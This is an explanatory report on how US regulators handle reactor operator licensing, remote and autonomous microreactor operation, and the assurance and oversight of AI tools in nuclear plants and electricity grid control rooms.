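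GLROs also keep the power to start a reactor shutdown and to approve an emergency departure from the plant's license conditions. The plant's design must let them start the shutdown immediately from wherever they work. There is no senior grade, so one GLRO can direct another.

A self-reliant plant still has operators. Its staffing plan must provide enough GLROs to monitor every fueled reactor continually and ensure that someone is always responsible for the plant. The people on shift must also be able to get help from an engineer who knows the plant.

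### GLROs, licensed operators and grid operators

The first two columns below show the two kinds of operator under Part 53. The third shows an operator certified by a European TSO.

| | GLRO | Individually licensed operator | TSO-certified grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A general license in the rule | A license the NRC issues to a named person | A certificate the employer issues |
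| Initial examination | The company gives it under an NRC-approved program | The NRC approves each examination, and either gives it or lets the company do so | The employer sets and gives it |
| Retesting | At an interval in the approved program | At least every 24 months | The employer decides, but a certificate lasts no more than five years before an extension |
| Medical examination under the operator rules | None | Every two years | None in the training and certification articles |
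| Action the safety case needs from the operator | None | Some, depending on the design | Redispatch, switching and manual load shedding |

Employers test both GLROs and European grid operators. But the NRC allows this for GLROs because the safety analysis does not depend on them, whereas a grid operator may have to prevent a blackout on any shift. The GLRO rules are therefore a poor argument for light certification of grid operators. To use the same reasoning, a grid company would first have to show that its network could survive the relevant faults without help from the control room, and that an operator's mistake could not defeat the automatic response.

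### Taking a signal from the grid

Part 53 allows load following in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside instructions or signals, which could come from an automatic grid control system. The NRC considers this kind of load following impermissible under the older section 50.54.

The condition is that something or someone at the plant can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation or that the equipment cannot meet. The company needs at least one of the following:

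- an automatic protection system set to act earlier than the reactor's normal protection
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator or GLRO

Suppose a reactor can normally produce 300 megawatts but is limited to 200 while one of its pumps is out for repair. The grid's automatic generation control sends a demand for 260. A control system that takes the pump outage into account can reject the demand and hold the output at 200.

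The early protection system would be a cruder way to block a request for more power. If the reactor normally trips at 110 percent of full power, the company might set the extra protection to act at 105 percent. This would keep the reactor safe, but if the protection shut it down, the grid would lose all 200 megawatts just when its operator had requested another 60. The operator would much prefer the control system to block the request before that happened.

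The third option works only if a person has enough time to act. Generation control can send a new signal every few seconds, which is too often for an operator to consider each one. The operator could watch the trend and disconnect the plant from the signal, but this would be adequate only if the reactor changed output slowly enough.

Part 53 also relaxes the rule on other equipment that can affect reactivity, such as turbine valves. Section 50.54(j) requires an operator's consent to operate this equipment, but Part 53 normally requires only that a licensed operator or GLRO be monitoring plant conditions. The monitoring requirement does not apply during load following.

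These conditions protect the reactor but leave others to protect the grid. The load-following paragraph does not require the plant to tell the grid operator when it has refused a request. In the example, the balancing authority would be 60 megawatts short until its controller obtained the power elsewhere. The two companies would need to agree on a signal showing the plant's available range, so that the grid's software did not keep requesting power outside that range.

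The source of the demand matters less because the control system rejects it at the plant. A faulty forecast, a mistyped instruction or a badly trained machine learning model could each result in the same demand for 260 megawatts, and the control system would reject it for the same reason each time.

### The microreactor proposal

The NRC has proposed going further for very small reactors in a new Part 57. It published the proposed rule, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), on 1 May and took comments until 15 June. Executive Order 14300 requires a final rule by 23 November.

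Part 57 was probably still a proposal in early October 2026, since the rule on reusing government test data was the first major rule finalized under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. If so, the NRC had not yet decided what to change in Part 57 in response to comments.

According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a design would have to meet two main criteria. An accident must not expose anyone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly what an average American receives from all sources in a year and a half. The reactor must contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

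Part 57 would classify plants by whether someone must act to keep the dose within 1 rem. Operators would need individual licenses at plants that depend on such action, called operator-dependent facilities. Operator-independent facilities could use GLROs.

This classification is simpler than the five tests in Part 53 but may be weaker in one respect. As the NRC describes it, the classification depends on whether the plant needs an operator's action. Under Part 53, it also depends on whether an operator's mistake could disable the safety features. Credible errors do count elsewhere in the proposal, for example in deciding which companies could design their own drug, alcohol and fatigue programs, but the final rule would be clearer if the definition of an operator-independent facility covered them too.

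The NRC would also review less in advance. It would still approve the GLRO examination program, but would check the training program only through inspections. It would allow load following on much the same terms as in Part 53.

### Remote operation and several reactors per operator

NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation among the features an applicant could propose. In remote operation, a person at another site sends the commands. In autonomous operation, closed-loop control runs the reactor, and a person may only monitor it. The application would have to describe the design features that make remote or autonomous operation possible.

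Operators would still need to be able to shut the reactor down immediately. A remote operator loses that ability if the communication link fails, so the company would have to show what the reactor does next. It might shut itself down after a set time without contact, or keep running within limits where it needs no supervision.

Under the NRC's standard fitness rules, people who operate or direct safety-significant equipment from a remote control station would face the same limits on working hours as people at the plant. The agency warns that small, isolated teams can be prone to groupthink, in which members hesitate to challenge an unsafe practice, and suggests that someone outside the team could observe them by video. Sites with too few workers to keep drug tests unpredictable would have to join a larger testing pool.

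Some sites might have no staff. If such a site used uranium more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel, the company would have to check its inventory at least every six months instead of every 12.

The newsletter writer genathekernel suggests in *NRC Part 57* that one licensed operator could in theory run a whole fleet of microreactors remotely. The proposed rule could allow this because it would replace fixed crew sizes with a staffing plan for each facility. The company would have to support the plan with human factors analysis, get the NRC's approval, and obtain a license amendment to change it. In a partial precedent, the NRC in 2021 approved a crew of three licensed operators to run up to 12 of NuScale's small reactors from one control room.

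A problem that affects every reactor at once is difficult for an operator who oversees several. Suppose one operator oversees ten reactors and needs four minutes to assess each alarm. The operator could easily handle ten alarms spread over a shift. But if a software error or a regional power failure set off all ten together, the operator would not get to the last reactor for 36 minutes.

The 36-minute wait should not cause a dangerous release at an operator-independent facility, although it could leave a remote town without power for longer. At an operator-dependent facility, it might exceed the time available to act. A staffing plan based on the average workload would not account for such waits, so the NRC would need to see crews tested with simultaneous faults.

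### The case for relying on design

Supporters want safety to depend more on the reactor's design and less on an operator's vigilance. People lose concentration when nothing happens for months, as the inattentive crews at Peach Bottom showed, but natural air flow can cool a reactor at any hour. The NRC bases its proposal on features such as passive cooling, materials that can absorb a lot of heat, and fuel whose power output falls as it gets hotter.

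Small size also helps, because there is less decay heat to remove. A reactor that had been producing 10 megawatts of heat gives off less than 0.7 megawatts just after a trip and about 0.13 megawatts an hour later. Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's advanced reactor office, compares the risk to that of research and test reactors, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*.

Cost is also a strong argument for letting small reactors run with fewer licensed operators. Four licensed operators on each of five rotating crews make 20 people, who might cost $4 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt plant running 90 percent of the time would spend about 50 cents per megawatt-hour on them. A 5-megawatt plant running as often would spend about $100, which is more than wholesale electricity usually sells for. If regulators required the same crew for both, few companies would build the smaller one.

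The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate. The NRC included savings from the whole proposal, including faster licensing, and assumed that companies would build many such reactors.

In *Part 57*, a blog post on the proposal, Devanney welcomes the GLRO provisions and the end of mandatory simulators at each plant. He doubts that qualifying designs will produce cheap electricity, and he objects that the NRC does not define which risk profiles are "comparable" to a microreactor's. A design slightly over the fuel limit could still use GLROs under Part 53 if it passed the five tests.

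### Objections and the NRC's answers

The main technical objection is that the safety analysis might be wrong. If engineers overlook a type of accident, they will also overlook what an operator would need to do about it. The NRC says it lets GLROs depart from license conditions in an emergency because it cannot predict every scenario.

That answer is only partly convincing, because the power to act is of little use to someone who seldom practices. The NRC expects some plants to go very long periods without anyone having to adjust the reactor by hand. It would require companies to keep GLROs proficient but let each company design its own program. Regular simulator exercises on accidents outside the safety analysis would be a better safeguard than legal authority alone.

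The NRC asked for comments on general licensing and on remote and autonomous operation. It normally answers comments when it issues a final rule, so its full replies on Part 57 should come then.

The NRC's recent rule on reusing government test data gives some idea of how the agency handles criticism. FedScoop reported that skeptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Oregon Department of Energy and New York's energy research authority. Opponents argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, and some commenters feared lower safety standards. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added a subsection clarifying that safety standards had not changed. These objections concerned test data rather than operators, but Part 57 also depends on the quality of the evidence behind a design.

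The NRC's capacity is also a concern. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with interns and fellows. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs there.

Experienced reviewers would matter even more under Part 57, because the NRC plans to treat questions it has settled for one plant as settled for later plants of the same design. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a standard design as operator-independent could remove the individual license requirement from every plant that uses it, whereas an examiner who passes a weak candidate puts one poor operator in a control room.

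## How nuclear regulators are preparing for AI

NRC reviewers will also have to evaluate machine learning if companies propose using it in reactors. As of early November 2026, no nuclear regulator appears to have approved it for a safety function, such as tripping a reactor or starting emergency cooling. Plants mostly use AI to search documents and plan work, and regulators are considering what evidence they would need before allowing it to do more.

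Regulators also use AI in their own offices. NRC staff identified 61 possible uses within the agency and judged that 36 of them suited current AI tools, according to Nuclear Engineering International. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes a chatbot already in use that answers employees' questions from NRC documents. A wrong answer could mislead a reviewer, but the chatbot does not operate anything at a plant.

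The NRC has published two plans with almost the same name. *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261, 2023) mainly prepares the agency to review AI that companies want to use. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders, September 2025) covers the agency's own productivity, data and staff training.

Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on its website. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so a plant described as using "super intelligence" may have only a document search tool.

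### Five levels of AI and autonomy

In its 2023 plan, the NRC sorted possible uses of AI into five "notional" levels. It described the levels only in general terms, so the plant examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Who decides | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People and conventional equipment | A circuit trips the reactor when coolant pressure falls below a set value |
| 1: Insight | A person, with help that does not affect plant safety or control | A search tool finds old repair records for a maintenance planner |
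| 2: Collaboration | A person, who checks and carries out recommendations that could affect safety or control | A model suggests how much to dilute the boron, and a licensed operator checks the figure and adds the water |
| 3: Operation | The machine, with a person supervising | A model moves the control rods to follow demand while an operator watches |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The machine, without relying on a person | A model runs an unstaffed microreactor and adapts when a sensor fails |

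Levels 1 and 2 are decision support, and levels 3 and 4 are closed-loop control. The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny, but the levels are not rules, and a company does not have to assign its software a level.

A reactor trip system is at level 0 even though it acts without a person. The NRC calls this automation because the system follows fixed rules, and it reserves "autonomous" for systems that act on what an algorithm has learned from data.

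The scale combines how much the machine decides with how much damage a mistake could do. The NRC defines level 1 partly by its lack of effect on safety, while every higher level could affect it. A model that ran an office building's heating without supervision would therefore fit none of the levels, because it would be fully autonomous but harmless to the reactor.

### What plants use now

The best-known example at an operating plant is a tool that searches technical documents at Diablo Canyon in California. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, began installing the tool, made by Atomic Canyon, in 2024. It belongs at level 1 as long as employees use it to find a document and then read the document itself. If a technician relied on the tool's summary of a valve procedure and the summary left out a step, the mistake could affect plant equipment.

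AI tools for working with documents are spreading quickly at American nuclear plants. Patel (2026) points out in *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* that employees have to find what they need in decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which it developed with industry groups. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 American reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and that most had accepted. These figures measure access and give little indication of how often employees use the tools or for what.

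Companies have presented other uses of AI at the NRC's public meetings. The agendas in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* include a Westinghouse program that helps arrange fuel in the core, software that sorts reports of plant problems, and a tool that helps engineers decide whether a plant change needs NRC approval. An error in this last tool could let a company make a change that the NRC should have reviewed first.

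Companies also plan to use AI in operator training. Nuclearn (2026), a software company, announced in August that it would work with the simulator maker GSE Solutions. GSE plans to let instructors describe a training scenario in ordinary language and have the software build it. The software would also summarize trainees' performance and adapt quizzes to their weaknesses. Separately, Nuclearn plans to use simulator data to develop decision support for operators.

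These are a vendor's plans, and the companies have not yet shown that the tools improve training. An instructor would need to check each scenario against the plant's real behavior, because if a pump recovers too quickly in the simulator, a crew could learn to wait when it should act.

### Combining autonomy with consequence

The Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. Their cooperation on new technologies had begun informally in March 2022, according to the CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. The paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), separates the two questions that the NRC's levels had mixed:

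| | A person decides with AI's help | AI decides, with a person supervising or little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: a document search tool | Region 2: automatic control of office heating |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: a tool that helps design or maintain a safety system | Region 4: AI-optimized control or protection |

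The examples in the lower row come from the regulators, and those in the upper row are illustrations.

In region 3, someone can check the output before anyone acts on it, although an error that escapes the check could still be serious. In region 4, a person may be able to check the output, but not soon enough to matter. The boundary depends on how much time there is for the check, so the same model could be in region 3 when it recommends a repair for next month and in region 4 when it responds to a falling water level.

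A tool that seems low-consequence can still affect reactor safety. The regulators give the example of AI that analyzes maintenance records for the turbine, which is not a safety system, and recommends less maintenance. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor also trips more often, and its safety systems have to operate more frequently. To find this risk, the company has to trace the effects of a bad recommendation beyond the equipment the tool was meant for.

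The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one country's approval of an AI use would not bind the other two.

### How operators would work with AI

Operators can learn the logic of a conventional protection circuit and usually recognize when it misbehaves. They cannot do this with many AI systems, because the workings are hidden. The three regulators warn that operators might second-guess everything such a system does, which would waste its benefits, or that automation bias might lead them to stop checking it, so that they would no longer be an effective backup.

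Returning control to a person is also difficult. Suppose a model controls the flow of feedwater and hands over to the operator when its readings look unlike its training data. The handover will happen when the plant is behaving strangely, and the operator may not have adjusted the flow by hand for months. The regulators therefore want designers to decide how the operator or the system will recognize that a person must step in, how control will pass between them, and when the AI can take control again.

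Training would have to cover how to recognize an AI failure, take over and later restore the system, and it would have to change when the model changes. The regulators advise keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists. They also say machine decision-making could have "profound impacts" on areas including the licensing of reactor operators. The paper leaves those impacts for later work, and Part 55 still has no provisions specific to AI.

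### Putting limits around a model

Nuclear safety analysis normally needs an estimate of how often a component will fail. The three regulators found that no method exists for calculating the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone could not provide significant assurance for most AI systems.

A simple calculation shows part of the problem. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that its failure probability is below about:

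3 / *n*

A machine-learning system would have to pass about 30,000 tests in a row to support a claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A computer might run that many, but the result supports the claim only if the tests represent the conditions the plant will face. Severe accidents are rare, so most test cases would come from simulations, which might share mistaken assumptions with the model's training data. Retraining the model could mean starting the tests over.

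The regulators suggest basing assurance on the equipment around the AI. Conventional systems can restrict a model's inputs and outputs, and independent systems can deal with the consequences if it fails. Limerick's designers prepared for a failure of its main protection software in a similar way, but with AI the surrounding systems have to compensate for a component whose reliability nobody can estimate.

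Suppose steam leaves a reactor at 1,000 kilograms per second and a model controls the feedwater that replaces it. A conventional limiter keeps the feedwater flow between 900 and 1,100 kilograms per second. If the model mistakenly sets the flow to 300, the limiter holds it at 900. That is still 100 too little, so the reactor loses 6 metric tons of water every minute. The limiter slows the water loss and leaves time to respond, but a separate protection system still has to trip the reactor if the water level falls too far.

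That protection system should not depend on the model or its sensors. If a faulty level sensor feeds both, the model might reduce the flow because the level appears high, and the protection system would not trip because it relies on the same reading.

The regulators also recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, which in many cases will not be AI. They accept that some uses could be worthwhile even if the AI may fail. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box might occasionally damage the box, but it would spare workers a regular dose of radiation. In other uses, a failure may be so severe that a company would find AI very hard to justify.

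### The NRC's search for gaps in its rules

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit contractor, reviewed the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations but are not binding. The NRC published the report in October 2024.

The institute began with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave a reviewer enough help to evaluate it. For guides that raised concerns, the institute then looked for conflicts in the underlying regulations.

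The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides, or at most about one in seven. The NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient" for AI and says more guidance might help in some areas. The institute sorted the gaps into eight categories, four of which directly concern operators and technicians.

Some regulatory guides assume that a person will do a task without saying that a person must. If a guide refers to an operator comparing two pressure readings, for example, it is unclear whether software could compare them instead. Most of the regulations require only that the task be done, so using software often conflicts with the guide's wording rather than the regulation. The rule that only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls is stricter. A company that wanted a learned model to move control rods would have to explain how a licensed operator remained in charge.

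**Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting** is the category with the most guides. A technician might test a pump every three months, while a model could monitor its vibration continuously for signs of wear. Monitoring might reveal a fault weeks earlier, but only a test shows that the pump will start when needed. The company would also have to decide how to test the model, which could become less accurate as the pump ages or after a repair changes its normal vibration.

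**Autonomous operation.** Control room guides include measures to keep the air breathable and radiation low during an accident. The institute suggested that if AI ran a plant with nobody in the control room, this guidance could focus on protecting equipment. That would make sense only if nobody needed to enter the room to recover from a failure. The same issue applies to the unstaffed microreactors that the NRC's proposed Part 57 might allow.

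The institute could not tell whether operators should keep training on tasks that AI had taken over, or whether AI systems should have a switch for handing control to a person. The two questions need the same answer, because operators have to keep practicing any task they may need to take back.

The other four categories concern:

- calculations made with AI, for which reviewers have too little guidance
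- tests before a plant starts operating, which may need to cover AI failures and cyberattacks
- software for safety-related uses, where existing guides apply but may need additions
- radiation protection, where AI could draft reports but some tasks appear to require a certified professional

The institute also found regulations that conflict with AI more directly. The rules for modeling emergency core cooling and the toughness of reactor metal call for models based on physics, so a company could not simply substitute a neural network trained to reproduce their results, however closely it matched them.

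### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

The NRC's regulations mostly specify what a plant must achieve and leave the choice of technology to the company. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads much of the agency's AI work, said in February 2025 that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Such rules also last longer. A regulation written around the AI of 2023 might already be out of date, and companies would have to follow it until the NRC finished another rulemaking.

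But a rule can permit AI without setting out how a company should prove that its AI is safe. An NRC working group that followed up on the assessment reported that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). Limerick's review took more than three years even though the NRC had reviewed digital protection systems before.

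The working group compared nine ways forward. Those it considered least desirable included leaving the rules and guidance unchanged, starting a new rulemaking, revising the guides one by one and relying on general AI standards. Its preferred options were all forms of guidance, from an informal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide covering every use of AI. It recommended that each technical area choose the form that suits it and that the NRC begin with the uses companies are most likely to propose.

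The institute had favored general guides on problems common to many uses, such as data quality and rare events. A single guide would help reviewers be consistent, but it might be too vague to settle a particular case. Inspectors checking a monitoring tool and engineers reviewing a cybersecurity plan need different instructions. The working group also asked whether companies would prefer to develop the guidance themselves. That could be quicker, but the NRC would have to check that they had not made the tests too easy.

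The existing rules are probably adequate for document search and many monitoring tools, because people can check the results and conventional safety systems remain in place. They are much less adequate for AI that would protect the reactor. The three regulators concluded in 2024 that nuclear standards for AI did not yet provide enough assurance where failure would have serious consequences, and that new standards were unlikely soon. A new regulation would not solve this until researchers can convincingly estimate how often such a system will fail.

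### Progress by late 2026

The *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists the tasks for carrying out the NRC's 2023 strategy. The first two were to assess the agency's own rules and the available technical standards. The NRC revised the plan in 2024, and the working group's recommendations were meant to inform later revisions.

In the most practical work since then, a trial review, researchers from the NRC and from Argonne and Sandia national laboratories worked through how a regulator might evaluate the safety of machine learning that monitors equipment condition. They discussed a draft report at an NRC symposium on 12 March 2026. Monitoring is a sensible place to start because the NRC has some experience with it. In 2000 the agency evaluated software that compares instrument readings to detect drift, and Dennis lists that evaluation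 among the precedents for modern machine learning.

In November 2025, the NRC promised on its web page *Artificial Intelligence* to further develop its framework for AI at plants over the next 12 months. A year later, its list of accomplishments included a steering committee, a workshop and the plan for its internal use of AI, but no new guide for reviewing AI at plants.

The workshop took place on 15 September 2026. The NRC (2026) had advertised updates on its regulatory readiness and demonstrations of its internal tools. The officials quoted in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* spoke mainly about the internal tools and said the agency would publish a new AI strategy within months. It is unclear how much of that strategy will concern plants.

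Other regulators are also at an early stage. In Britain, the ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* describes how companies and regulators can explore a proposed use of AI together before anyone seeks formal permission. One aim is to reduce hazards at old nuclear sites sooner. The approach could suit Britain's system well, because companies must make their own safety cases and would learn early which arguments ONR finds weak.

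Canada's regulator has worked on AI mainly through the joint paper with Britain and the United States. The French regulator, ASNR, is developing a method with the NRC and the German safety organization GRS for using language-processing software in nuclear oversight. The American part of the project classifies reports of plant events. Because the project concerns regulators' own use of AI, it is little guide to what ASNR would accept in a French control room.

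The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a technical report in a series that shares good practice. The agency also runs a network with a working group on AI for existing plants and those due to open within about five years. The IAEA does not license reactors, so national regulators would still have to approve any use of AI that needs permission.

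### The NRC's staff and independence

Reviewing a learned model requires NRC staff who understand both reactors and machine learning. In 2023, the agency acknowledged that it would have to compete for AI specialists. It planned to recruit through internships and university programs and to train existing employees. The staff losses that Commissioner Crowell described to Congress and the White House's proposed job cuts make this harder.

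As part of its response, the agency brought its data, AI and software development staff together in June 2026. It also assigns technical specialists to its regulatory offices. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, told the September workshop that she wanted AI to reduce inspectors' paperwork and help newer employees draw on decades of institutional knowledge. That could free up reviewers' time, but it would not teach them to recognize badly chosen training data in a company's application.

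Some also question whether the NRC can refuse an application that the government wants it to approve. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, shortly after ordering the agency to rewrite its regulations. Ho Nieh, the current chairman, told the NRC's annual conference in March 2026 that the agency remained independent but that this did not mean isolation from other federal agencies. According to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), he promised to carry out its mission "with safety, efficiency, and speed" and defined success as "shovels in the ground", meaning that construction had begun on licensed projects.

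Carusone likewise said the agency must not let AI compromise the quality or independence of its decisions. These assurances are hard to test in advance. The number of construction starts is also an awkward measure of a regulator's success, because the regulator can increase it by approving weaker applications. The first proposal to use AI in region 4 will provide better evidence, especially if the NRC publishes an evaluation as detailed as Limerick's and explains which of the company's claims it did not accept.

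## How AI tools enter grid control rooms and what the rules require

A grid company can usually give its operators a machine learning tool without asking a regulator first. No grid authority reviews the software the way the NRC reviewed Limerick's protection system. Even so, companies have adopted machine learning slowly. They use it mainly for forecasting. A few tools recommend actions, but there is little public evidence of learned models switching transmission equipment by themselves.

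The table covers tools at ERCOT, PJM and TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of the German one. The ERCOT entries come from its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), and the TenneT entry comes from the company's own paper, *GridOptions tool*. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes what PJM tried.

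| Company and subject | Part the tool plays | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT: battery charge and large flexible loads | Forecasting | In use, 2025 |
| PJM: power exchanged with neighbors | Forecasting | Dropped by 2024 despite good tests |
| ERCOT: unusual market prices | Screening | In development, 2025 |
| PJM: unusual local demand | Screening | Dropped by 2024 |
| TenneT: next-day congestion (GridOptions) | Recommended switching | In use |
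| PJM: load-shedding plans | Recommended load shedding | Tested but not in use, 2024 |

### Forecasting

ERCOT forecasts how much energy the batteries on its grid will hold, because an empty battery cannot help when the sun sets and demand stays high. The forecast updates every hour and covers the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast is the average of forecasts from seven machine learning models, and a separate neural network gives an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff see the results in an internal web tool for analyzing market issues, so it is unclear how much the control room relies on them.

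Forecasts don't include recommendations, but an operator who relies on a wrong forecast can still run short of power. Suppose a forecast shows that batteries will hold 3,000 megawatt-hours at 7 p.m., but they hold only 1,800. An operator who planned around it will be 600 megawatts short for two hours and may not have time to start another power station.

PJM's model for forecasting power exchanges with its neighbors performed very well on some of PJM's borders, but it failed because volunteers had built it alongside their regular jobs and nobody was available to maintain it. Models need maintenance because they become less accurate as grid conditions move away from those in their training data. In the spring of 2020, pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4 percent, a change that no model trained on earlier years would have predicted.

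### Alarm and contingency screening

There is little public evidence of machine learning being used to screen alarms in transmission control rooms. ERCOT's price tool comes fairly close, but it serves the staff who check market results. They currently use fixed rules to check for faulty input data, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT lists finding the source of oscillations and spotting bad measurements as possible future uses.

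PJM built a tool that flagged unusual demand at individual points on its network. Staff could watch the flags appear as a storm crossed the region, but the flags did not help them decide what to do, so PJM ended the project.

Missed warnings are more dangerous than useless ones. Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC standards in Texas, built a small teaching example for a talk in March 2026. Its model predicted which points on a test network were likely to have voltage problems. According to the slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, the model was right about 38 of 45 points, or 84 percent, but it missed five of the 21 points at risk, almost a quarter. The example shows why a company should ask what share of real problems a model misses, as well as how accurate it is overall, though it used a single snapshot of a local network and so is no guide to what a commercial product can do.

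ERCOT limits the scope of some real-time contingency analysis because the calculations are slow, and it thinks machine learning could speed them up. If a model only sets the order in which the conventional program simulates contingencies, a mistake delays a warning, but the operator may never get the warning if the model is used to leave some contingencies out.

### Recommended switching and redispatch

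Operators can relieve an overloaded line without paying any power station to change its output. They change how lines connect at a substation, which sends power along other routes. Choosing a change is difficult because there are so many combinations. With 100 possible switching actions, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Simulating every set of three at one per second would take about 45 hours, and the answer would apply to only one moment of the day.

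GridOptions searches for switching plans that work throughout the next day. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of research on such switching, calls it the first decision support tool of its kind in real control rooms. GridOptions gives operators several plans to choose from, and they keep full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). Working a day ahead also gives operators time to check a plan.

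Operators have much less time to decide when they work in real time. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes an operator who starts monitoring at 7:00 with two forecast problems. One might occur at about 9:00, and any of three actions could correct it afterward. The other might occur at about 8:30, and the only remedy is a preventive action that the operator must accept or reject within a couple of minutes. A tool that ranked the problems by size alone could draw attention to the less urgent one.

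Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) studied switching tools from several suppliers. Its *Network Topology Optimisation* concludes that such tools will become an essential part of daily operation, partly because manual methods become harder once two or three actions are combined. For now, NESO found, the tools are used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. It also found that programs that calculate voltage as well as power flow were still too slow for use during the day, and that the screens were too basic for control-room work. A fast tool that ignores voltage would have been little help in Spain, where voltage got out of control.

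PJM tested software to help operators plan which customers to disconnect in an emergency. During a windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered the utility AEP to disconnect customers to reduce the risk of cascading outages. Its procedures were designed for one contingency and one overload at a time, but the storm had caused 16 transmission outages and left operators with ten contingencies to consider. Researchers later developed a method that calculates how much load to shed for several overloads together and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it.

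More tools of this kind are coming. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (July 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy was funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In Europe, the research project AI4REALNET has produced an open-source operator assistant called AINETUS. LF Energy, which hosts open-source energy software, lists TenneT and the French TSO RTE among the partners. Developers are also connecting language models to grid simulators so that engineers can request studies in plain language. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first version of such a system as a testbed.

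### Closed-loop control

Transmission companies have used closed-loop control for decades, but with fixed logic. Even RTE's newer zone controllers, which can reduce wind output to relieve an overload, solve an optimization problem that engineers specified.

Data quality is one obstacle to putting a learned model in that position. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that missing or wrong measurements are common on real grids, and that tiny input changes can mislead a data-driven model. In a closed loop, no operator would see a senseless command before the system sent it.

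### What NERC says about the operator's role

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It surveys the industry's use of AI and classifies modes of operation by how much the software does without the operator. NERC says the operator should have the final input on any action AI generates. It also warns that a human in the loop can become one in name only.

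Suppose, for example, that software proposes 40 switching actions in an hour and an operator needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take two hours, so the operator can approve all 40 within the hour only by leaving at least half unchecked, and the log will still show 40 human approvals.

The white paper is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no standard. NERC and FERC do not appear to have followed it with a binding rule on AI in control rooms. Much of their recent work concerns data centers as consumers of electricity. NERC plans to file standards on these large computing loads with FERC by the end of 2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*. A FERC action that took effect on 26 May 2026 concerns cybersecurity standards for virtualization, which lets several separate systems share the same hardware. That may make new software easier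 to install, but the standards do not address whether the software gives good advice.

Some existing standards apply to AI tools without mentioning them. NERC's TOP-010-1(i), in effect since 2018, requires transmission operators to have a process for handling poor data and poor analysis in their real-time assessments. They must also have a monitor that alerts control room staff if the alarm software fails, as it did in Ohio in 2003. A monitor that checks only whether a program is running would not detect that a learned model has got worse. PER-005, the training standard, applies to an AI tool only if the company decides that the tool changes a task on its list of reliability-related tasks.

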